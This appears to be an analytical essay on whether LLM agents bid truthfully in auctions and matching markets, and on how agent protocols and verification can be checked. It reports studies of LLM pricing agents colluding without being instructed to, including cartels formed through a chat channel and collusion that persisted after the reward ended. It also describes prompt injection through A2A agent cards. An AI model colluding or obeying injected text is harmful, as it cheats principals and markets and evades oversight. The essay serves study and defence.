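For the bidder, a small error usually matters very little. It changes the result only if the best rival bid falls between the false bid and the true value. If that rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $M$, a bid that misses the true value by $d$ costs on average

$$\frac{d^2}{2M}.$$

With $M = 100$, errors like those of the smaller Llama model would cost an agent about 0.15 per auction, compared with an average profit of 40.5 for an honest agent. But the cost grows with the square of the error, so an agent that occasionally misses by 20 loses far more than one that always misses by 2.

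When a bidder bids too low, other people can lose more than the bidder does. If the runner-up bids 60 instead of 65, the seller loses 5 and the runner-up loses nothing. If every bidder bids 12% below its value, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the seller gets 12% less. Checking only who won would miss both losses.

Auctions can also look more efficient when all the agents make the same error. An agent that values an item at 100 and bids 88 will beat a lower-value agent that shades its bids in the same way, but it will lose to an honest rival that values the item at 90. Albayaydh and Zhao tested only auctions in which all the agents used the same model, so the perfect efficiency they found may not carry over to mixed markets.

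Checking whether an agent bids exactly its value can also help show why it bids as it does. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid 82% of its value on average when winners paid their own bids, and 88% when they paid the second-highest bid. In its plans, the model often proposed bidding just below its value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, but the model mostly kept doing it in the second-price auction, where it can only make the model miss profitable purchases.

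### Newer models and unfamiliar wording

The main experiment tested four older models, including GPT-4o, in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. On average, the models bid between $0.50 and $5.30 too little, whereas people in laboratories tend to bid too much. Some remedies that help people also helped the models. In an ascending auction, the models bid only $0.10 to $1.20 too little on average. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about what their rivals would bid made the errors larger.

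Zhu and colleagues then tested the newer models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' average error under the standard description was three cents, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Changing the description of the auction, but not its rules, made much of this truthful bidding disappear. The new description, modelled on the menu descriptions that Gonczarowski and colleagues devised to make strategy-proofness easier to see, said that each bidder faces a "price to win" equal to the highest rival bid. Claude Sonnet 5 had been exactly truthful, but its average error rose to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models still bid their exact values. Most of Claude's errors came from plans that correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders.

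This suggests that some models bid truthfully because they recognise a textbook auction, not because they work out its incentives from the rules. An operator may describe its auction differently, so a test that uses the textbook description can overstate how truthfully an agent will bid in practice.

### Matching mechanisms

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five matching mechanisms. Five agents each ranked five possible partners. All knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would improve their match. The researchers described the same markets as matching people to jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran each combination 100 times.

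| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for those ranking? | Truthful lists from models | Truthful lists from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random priority | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The efficiency-adjusted version reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that blocked somebody else without helping the applicant. Unlike standard deferred acceptance, it is not strategy-proof. The first two rows are the fairest comparison with people because they use preferences and instructions from an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. People in that experiment were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version, while the models were more truthful under standard deferred acceptance, as the theory would suggest.

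The fifth mechanism was Boston's old school-assignment mechanism, in which schools accept students immediately, so a student rejected by her first choice may find her second already full. The models misreported far more often here, and those that did often got a partner they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had reported truthfully.

Misreports were less successful under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Even in markets where a profitable lie existed, many agents told a different one and ended up worse off. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools, no lie can help the agent that tells it, so the models' misreports were errors. They still reduced efficiency, and in some of the job markets fewer than half of the resulting matchings were efficient for the applicants.

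A truthfulness rate therefore means little unless we know whether lying benefited the agent. The misreports are evidence of a weakness in the rules under Boston's mechanism, but of a weakness in the agent under top trading cycles.

GPT-5.2 also misreported more in the job market than in the school markets, although the mathematics was identical. The model ran with its separate reasoning step switched off, so the results may understate what it can do.

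Agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that organisers could use this by publishing clear explanations of their mechanisms for future models to learn from. The "price to win" result is a reason for caution, since a model that has learned the right theorem may still apply the wrong one.

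### A program that checks the agents' messages

The same researchers also let agents negotiate matches freely. When they paired the agents at random, no setting produced stable matchings more than 60% of the time, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance.

Albayaydh and Zhao tried to improve negotiation without changing the models. Two agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued each unit of the first good at 2 and each unit of the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent the good it values more creates a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally creates 300. The agents either chatted freely or exchanged offers in a fixed format, with or without a checking program between them.

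The checker reads each message before the other agent receives it. If a message breaks a rule, for example by giving the wrong turn number, the checker returns it to the sender. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, the checker adds a note and passes it on. It also records everything.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: average share of maximum value | Standard deviation | Llama 4 Scout: average share of maximum value | Standard deviation |
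|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 75.3% | 10.2 points | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 15.2 points | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Fixed format with checker | 78.2% | 8.3 points | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

These figures cover only negotiations that ended in agreement, which included all the fixed-format ones. The free-chat averages are close to the 75% that an equal split would give.

The checker nearly halved the spread of outcomes for the smaller model, although part of that reduction only offset the spread that the fixed format had added. Albayaydh and Zhao say the spread also fell with the larger model, but a drop from 6.6 to 5.8 points in 30 trials could easily be chance. The checker had little effect on the averages. It enforces the rules of the exchange, but it cannot detect a false value in a correctly formatted message.

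In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs with private costs, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. A programming gap also gave agents the same instructions in every condition, and the researchers ran out of access to the model before they could run the other two conditions. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against the checker, but it shows that agents may not manage to complete a protocol at all.

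### High prices without instructions

An agent can also follow every rule of a market and still cooperate with its competitors. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported an early result of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents set prices for competing sellers and quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly innocuous changes to the instructions substantially affected prices, and concern about starting a price war partly explained the agents' pricing.

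Researchers had already seen simpler learning programs set high prices. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. A language model can start setting prices as soon as it has read its instructions.

No theorem about strategy-proofness covers these markets. Sellers who meet repeatedly can profit by keeping prices high, because a seller who undercuts the others today may face lower prices tomorrow. The proofs for auctions assume that bidders make no side deals, and the experiments show how readily agents find something similar to such deals.

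Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reproduced the high prices. They also found them in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and prices should fall almost to cost. In that set-up, the agents saw the full price history, including their rival's prices. When agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, prices fell close to the competitive level. Further tests suggested that the information agents received mattered more than the form of their answer. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, although results varied widely between runs.

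*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets where all the buyers and sellers are language models and both sides post offers. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, and pressure to make more profit increased it.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes another simulated market, in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One seller proposed to "set all asks at 63 next cycle". Nobody had asked the agents to collude, but their instructions made profit their only goal.

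Messages like this are an unmodelled action for any proof that treats the agents' bids as their only moves.

Agents may not need to exchange messages to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets between them without communicating directly. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward kept colluding after the reward ended, even when the researchers told them it had ended. When one agent was replaced, the other still colluded. Wiping the agents' memory stopped the collusion, but a partial wipe often did not.

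It is less certain how well these results apply to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real sellers will have different models, instructions and information. Bichler and colleagues found that high prices did not last against one opponent, a simple learning program that stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped pricing high and both prices fell. But differences between agents do not always restore competition. In *Sticky Collusion*, collusion formed again around a remaining agent while the reward was available, even when the newcomers used other models.

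None of these experiments used a second-price auction, where a bidding ring should be more stable. Evidence that agents collude in markets less favourable to collusion is a good reason to test for it in second-price auctions too.

### How agents differ from human participants

Someone testing AI agents can write an agent's value into its instructions and compare that value with the agent's bid, whereas economists who study school and residency matches can rarely see what applicants really want. The tester can also run the same auction thousands of times, changing one phrase at a time.

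A colluder can practise through repeated trials that take little effort. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that automatically optimised instructions led agents to stable prices near the monopoly level, and that the strategy also worked in new markets.

When thousands of participants use copies of one model with similar instructions, a tester can learn about all of them by studying one. But the copies are not independent observations, so a tester who treats every run as a new participant will be too confident in the result. About 40% of the 14,073 sealed second-price plans that Zhu and colleagues analysed were exact duplicates. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) also found that language models' auction decisions varied less than people's, both within a single agent and between agents. In a real market, thousands of agents could all make an error that only a few people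 would make.

Being able to copy an agent probably helps colluders more than it helps testers. The two small bidders in Ausubel and Milgrom's example had to trust each other to raise their bids. An agent facing a copy of itself might predict the other's bid by working out its own, which would leave no message for an investigator to find. This is an inference, not an experimental result, and copies do not always cooperate. Some of the identical agents in the study by Bichler and colleagues competed with each other and drove prices down.

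Shared training gives different agents the same textbook knowledge, which makes them more truthful in auctions they recognise. But it may also give them the same idea of an obvious price to settle on, even if rival companies built them.

Instructions that an investigator can read and replay mainly help testers. Explicit collusion between human bidders is hard to prove from their bids alone, but with agents, an investigator could rerun the auction without the rival's messages and see whether the bids change. Reading an agent's reasoning is not enough, because in one experiment reported in the survey, the model that reasoned most faithfully still kept prices above the competitive level.

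However, a replay needs more than the written instructions. The price histories shown to the agents changed the outcome in one experiment, and the agents' memories sustained collusion in another. An investigator would need the price histories, the memories and the exact version of the model, and the company under investigation may be the one that has to preserve them.

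## What must be checked in a protocol for AI agents?

The agent protocol partly determines which records an investigator can replay. It is the set of rules and message formats that AI agents use to exchange offers, bids or tasks for their principals, the people or companies they represent. Two open standards have become the usual choice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets an agent find other agents and give them tasks.

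MCP and A2A both had major new versions in 2026, and neither covers incentives. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A defines agent cards, which describe what an agent can do and how to reach it; tasks, which are units of work with a state such as "working" or "completed"; messages, which carry text or data between agents; and artifacts, which are the finished products. A bid would travel inside a message, and a false bid in the right format is a valid message. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that nothing in MCP or A2A guarantees that a negotiation will be efficient or strategy-proof.

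The July 2026 version of MCP mainly makes the system easier to run on many servers. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it. The new version also standardizes the names of the identifiers used to trace a request across systems, which would help an investigator reconstruct an auction. Under the project's new rules, a change to the standard (a "Standards Track" proposal) can't become final until the conformance suite includes a test for it. These tests only check whether software follows the standard, so passing them doesn't show that an agent couldn't gain by lying.

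Agents can now sign their A2A cards. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes this as a way to verify identity, but according to Ghumare, a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. The reader still has to find out who holds the key, and A2A has no standard registry for looking that up.

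Other groups are working on payments. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and then donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). One FIDO group will develop AP2 further, and another will work on how users can safely delegate actions to agents (PYMNTS, *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*). EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has a similar project (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Walmart and others are developing a standard for dealings between personal agents and businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). The payment standards establish whether an agent has permission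 to spend, but an agent with full permission can still misstate what something is worth to its principal.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. To verify a mechanism, researchers write its rules as a mathematical function, state the property they want as a theorem, and construct a proof that the program accepts.

In the 2010s, Marco Caminati, Manfred Kerber, Christoph Lange and Colin Rowat used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a VCG auction for several items gives exactly one outcome for any valid set of bids. They then generated auction software from the verified definition, which removes one source of programming errors. Their theorem did not address truthful bidding, but Gilles Barthe and colleagues later produced a machine-checked proof that it is the best strategy under VCG.

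For a single item, such a theorem applies the definition of strategy-proofness to any bidder $i$ with true value $v_i$, any other bid $b_i$ and any rival bids $b_{-i}$:

$$v_i\,x_i(v_i,b_{-i})-p_i(v_i,b_{-i})\;\ge\;v_i\,x_i(b_i,b_{-i})-p_i(b_i,b_{-i}),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 if it loses, and $p_i$ is what it pays.

Most of the assumptions are visible in this formula. The same $b_{-i}$ appears on both sides, so the rivals neither react to the bidder nor coordinate with it. Only the bidder's own result appears, so the bidder does not care what the others get. Each $i$ is one bidder with one bid. The functions $x$ and $p$ never change, so the operator always follows the rules. A proof assistant can confirm that the inequality follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold for ten programs bidding over the internet.

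The formula also treats $v_i$ as a fixed number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) concludes that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on their prompts. An agent that values an hour of computing at $90 under one description and $70 under another has no single honest bid.

Some auctions, including those a neural network has learned from examples, are too complicated for a general proof. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calculates the most a bidder could gain by lying in such an auction and compares it with the usual test, in which a program searches for profitable lies. In one auction with two bidders and two items, each worth at most 1, the search found an average gain of 0.009, while the certified figure was 0.014. Across the paper's experiments, the search found between 53% and 84% of the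 certified amount, so a test that finds only small gains may have missed larger ones.

Even the certified figure is limited. Each calculation covers one combination of true values, and only one bidder may change its bid.

More recent work on agent protocols often provides less than a full proof. Albayaydh and Zhao, for example, placed a program between negotiating agents to check each message as it arrives. They chose this over model checking, which examines every state a system could reach, because checking messages as they arrive is fast enough for live negotiations. The program can stop an invalid message but proves nothing about messages the agents have not yet sent.

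### Ten agents and one hour of computing time

Suppose ten agents bid for an hour on a computing cluster in a sealed second-price auction. The hour is worth $90 to agent A, $80 to B, $60 to C and less to the other seven. If all the premises hold, A wins and pays $80. The table shows what could happen if each premise failed on its own.

| Failure | Result | Check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
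| Text on B's card misleads A | B wins for $60 | Plant misleading text in trial auctions | Test |
| B stays out in return for a favour | A wins for $60 | Watch messages, then rerun without them | Live monitoring and test |
| One company owns A and B | A wins for $60 | Find out who controls each bid | Identity check |
| B gains $25 if A is delayed | B wins for $90 | Change the rivals but not their bids | Test |
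| A understates how long its job takes | A wins for $80 and overruns | Compare the claim with actual use | Audit |
| The operator reads the bids and adds one of $89 | A wins for $89 | Commit to bids in advance and inspect the records | Cryptographic proof and audit |

The figures are invented. The first failure comes from security research on A2A, and the others are inferences from human markets rather than observed failures of an auction like this one.

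Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has described agent cards whose text puts hidden instructions into the prompt of the agent that reads them. If B's card causes A's model to treat bids above $50 as invalid, A bids $50 and loses. The proof does not cover this because the only moves it considers are bids. Trial auctions can show whether a particular trick works on A, but only if the testers have thought of it. A signature on the card does not protect A, because B can sign its own misleading text.

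B may also help A on purpose. If B stays out of the auction in return for part of A's next job, A saves $20 and B has no reason to break the agreement, as in human bidding rings. Monitoring the agents' messages and rerunning the auction without those messages might expose this deal. These checks would miss a deal made through a channel unknown to the platform, such as a file that both agents can edit, and they would miss agents that coordinate without exchanging messages.

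A company that owns both agents can withhold B's bid, which would have lost anyway, without needing a deal. Television companies could similarly withhold one station to raise the price of another. An identity check must therefore establish who controls each bid as well as who signed each card. It would still miss two independent companies that hire the same bidding service, unless the platform also asks bidders which services they use. The DISH Network dispute showed that questions of control can take years to settle.

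Inventing extra agents would not help anyone in this auction, but it could if the platform sold several hours in packages under VCG or limited each agent to one hour a day.

An agent that gains from a rival's delay is harder to handle because it may have no bid that is always best. Suppose A and B are racing to serve the same client, so B earns an extra $25 if A has to wait. If A bids $90, B should bid more, because winning brings $80 + $25 − $90 = $15. But if A bids only $50 and another agent bids $90, A will have to wait whether or not B wins. B would then lose $10 by winning, so it should bid less than $90.

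A tester can keep B's value and the rival bids the same and change only which rival makes the highest of those bids. If B knows who its rivals are but cares only about its own result, it should bid the same every time. Balcan and colleagues show how to estimate how much bidders gain by lying in second-price auctions with spiteful bidders. Their estimate needs a sample of what bidders really want, and halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Neither method can detect a motive that B's owner adds after the test.

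The auction also depends on what agents say about their jobs. Suppose A's job takes 90 minutes, and the platform accepts only jobs that fit into an hour. An honest A could not take part, and B would win for $60. If A claims the job takes 60 minutes, it wins and delays the next customer by half an hour. A2A would not flag the claim, because the names, tags and examples it uses to describe skills have no agreed meaning. Usage records would reveal the overrun afterwards, and stopping every job after an hour would remove most of the benefit of lying. But the records can't show whether A lied or made a bad estimate, and an agent that overstates its needs can hide this by running useless calculations.

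The last thing to check is whether the operator can manipulate the auction. Cryptographic commitments, like the sealed envelopes in the deferred-revelation auction, would prevent the operator from choosing a false bid of $89 after seeing A's bid. An audit could then compare A's payment with the bids. Neither safeguard would catch a false bidder that the operator planted in advance and that happened to come second. Auditing a single auction would also not reveal whether the operator used its bids to set the minimum price in later auctions, as Google's ad exchange did.

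These checks can conflict. Checking for collusion requires reading the agents' messages and bids, and an operator with that access could cheat more easily. The monitor should therefore be independent of the operator, although the agents must then trust another party.

### Separating talk from settlement

One way to limit the damage is to let agents discuss anything but make an agreement binding only when it passes a separate, stricter process. AP2 does this for purchases. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, to do all the checking. When the user is absent, a purchase works roughly as follows.

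1. The user signs a mandate that sets limits on what the agent may buy. The signing screen must not rely on a language model.
2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the final terms.
3. The agent signs a second mandate, which a cryptographic code ties to those exact terms.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the user's limits before any money moves.

In the computing example, A's user could authorise up to $90 for one hour. If another agent persuaded A to pay $200, the payment would fail. If B's card led A to bid $50, every check would pass, because $50 is below the limit. The mandates protect users against unauthorised spending but not against poor bargaining. They also leave signed evidence of what the user approved, in case of a later dispute.

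The separation doesn't prevent collusion either. B's promise to stay out of the auction was never binding, but collusion in a second-price auction doesn't require a binding promise.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) applies a similar separation to agents that sell advice. Suppose several agents propose ways to move a company's software to new servers, and a language model chooses a plan, judges whether it worked and decides what to pay. The winning agent might word its proposal to improve its later evaluation too. Under Della Penna's design, a proposal may influence the choice of plan, but the agent's payment must be based on evidence from elsewhere, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

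Some influence may remain, and Della Penna calculates how much is tolerable. Let $\gamma$ be what an agent expects to lose by giving dishonest advice when it cannot influence its evaluation. Let $D$ be the most it could gain from swaying the company's decision, $L$ the amount by which its pay can vary with the evaluation, and $\varepsilon$ the most by which its own report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. Honest advice remains best if

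$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 10$, $D = 2$ and $L = 50$, the influence $\varepsilon$ must be below 8%. If the company doubles all the payments, $\gamma$ rises to 20 and $L$ to 100, but the limit rises only to 9%. Scaling up the payments further can outweigh an agent's interest in the decision, but the limit never reaches 10%, so higher pay cannot make up for an evaluator that the agent can manipulate to that degree.

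The company also has to know what $\varepsilon$ is. According to Della Penna, testing the evaluator from the outside cannot establish that the influence is small when many different evaluations are possible. The design has to limit this influence, for example by adding enough randomness that no single report can change the result much. Della Penna says the separation does not address collusion, cloned agents or identity, which other parts of the system have to handle.

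### How much checking is worth paying for?

Full verification may cost more than the failures it prevents. A zero-knowledge proof could let an agent show that an approved model produced its bid, without revealing the model's inner workings. But Guo found that such proofs multiply the computation needed for each non-linear step in a neural network by 110 to 190. A matching theoretical limit means better methods can reduce this only by a constant factor. That is a lot of extra computation for a bid on an hour of computing worth $90, and the proof would not show whether the same company also owned the runner-up.

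Privacy is another objection. Live monitoring may expose confidential instructions, and ownership checks may reveal which companies are working together. Balcan and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the reasons organisations avoid strategy-proof mechanisms. AP2 reduces the problem by having agents reveal only the limits relevant to a purchase. But it lets one company perform several roles, so a seller that also checks payments might learn how much a buyer was willing to spend.

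In large markets, an approximate guarantee may be enough. Suppose a cluster sells many identical hours, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. One agent wants two hours, each worth $42 to it. If it asks for both, the price is $40 and the agent gains $4. If it asks for only one, the bidder at $40 gets the other hour, and the price falls to the next bid. With few bidders, that might be $35, so the agent gains $7 by understating its demand. With thousands of bidders, the next bid might be $39.95, and the agent would gain only $2.05, less than the $4 from asking for both.

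Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this idea into a general standard. Let $\phi_n(r,m)$ be an agent's chances of each result when it reports $r$ in a market of $n$ agents and the others' reports are independent draws from a distribution $m$. Let $u_t$ measure how much an agent with true preferences $t$ likes those chances. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such $m$ that gives every possible report some chance and any small $\varepsilon$, a large enough market satisfies

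$$u_t\big(\phi_n(t,m)\big)\;\ge\;u_t\big(\phi_n(r,m)\big)-\varepsilon$$

for all $t$ and $r$. The guarantee is an average over what the others might report. There may still be rare cases in which one agent can move the price a lot, but an agent would have to know that it was in one.

Deferred acceptance and auctions that charge every winner the same price meet this standard. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids fail it however many bidders there are, and so does Boston's old school-assignment mechanism. Azevedo and Budish argue that in large markets, meeting this weaker standard matters more than exact strategy-proofness, because the mechanisms with well-documented misreporting problems fail it.

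The Wharton business school has relied on the weaker guarantee to allocate places on courses. In its manual, the school told students that they could not influence the prices because each was "only one of 1600 students", and that they should therefore report their true preferences. The administrators had worried about how easily students could game the old system, but they did not mind that the new one was only approximately strategy-proof.

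A market with many AI agents may not be large in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that each participant cares only about its own result, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains from a rival's delay. It also assumes that one participant's choice leaves the others' reports unchanged. A company that controls a third of the agents can move the price by changing all their bids together, and a market with 1,600 agents and two owners may be no safer than one with two bidders. Copies of one model that reason alike might have a similar effect even without a common owner. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental finding, but it suggests that a platform should count independent decision-makers before relying on the size of its market.
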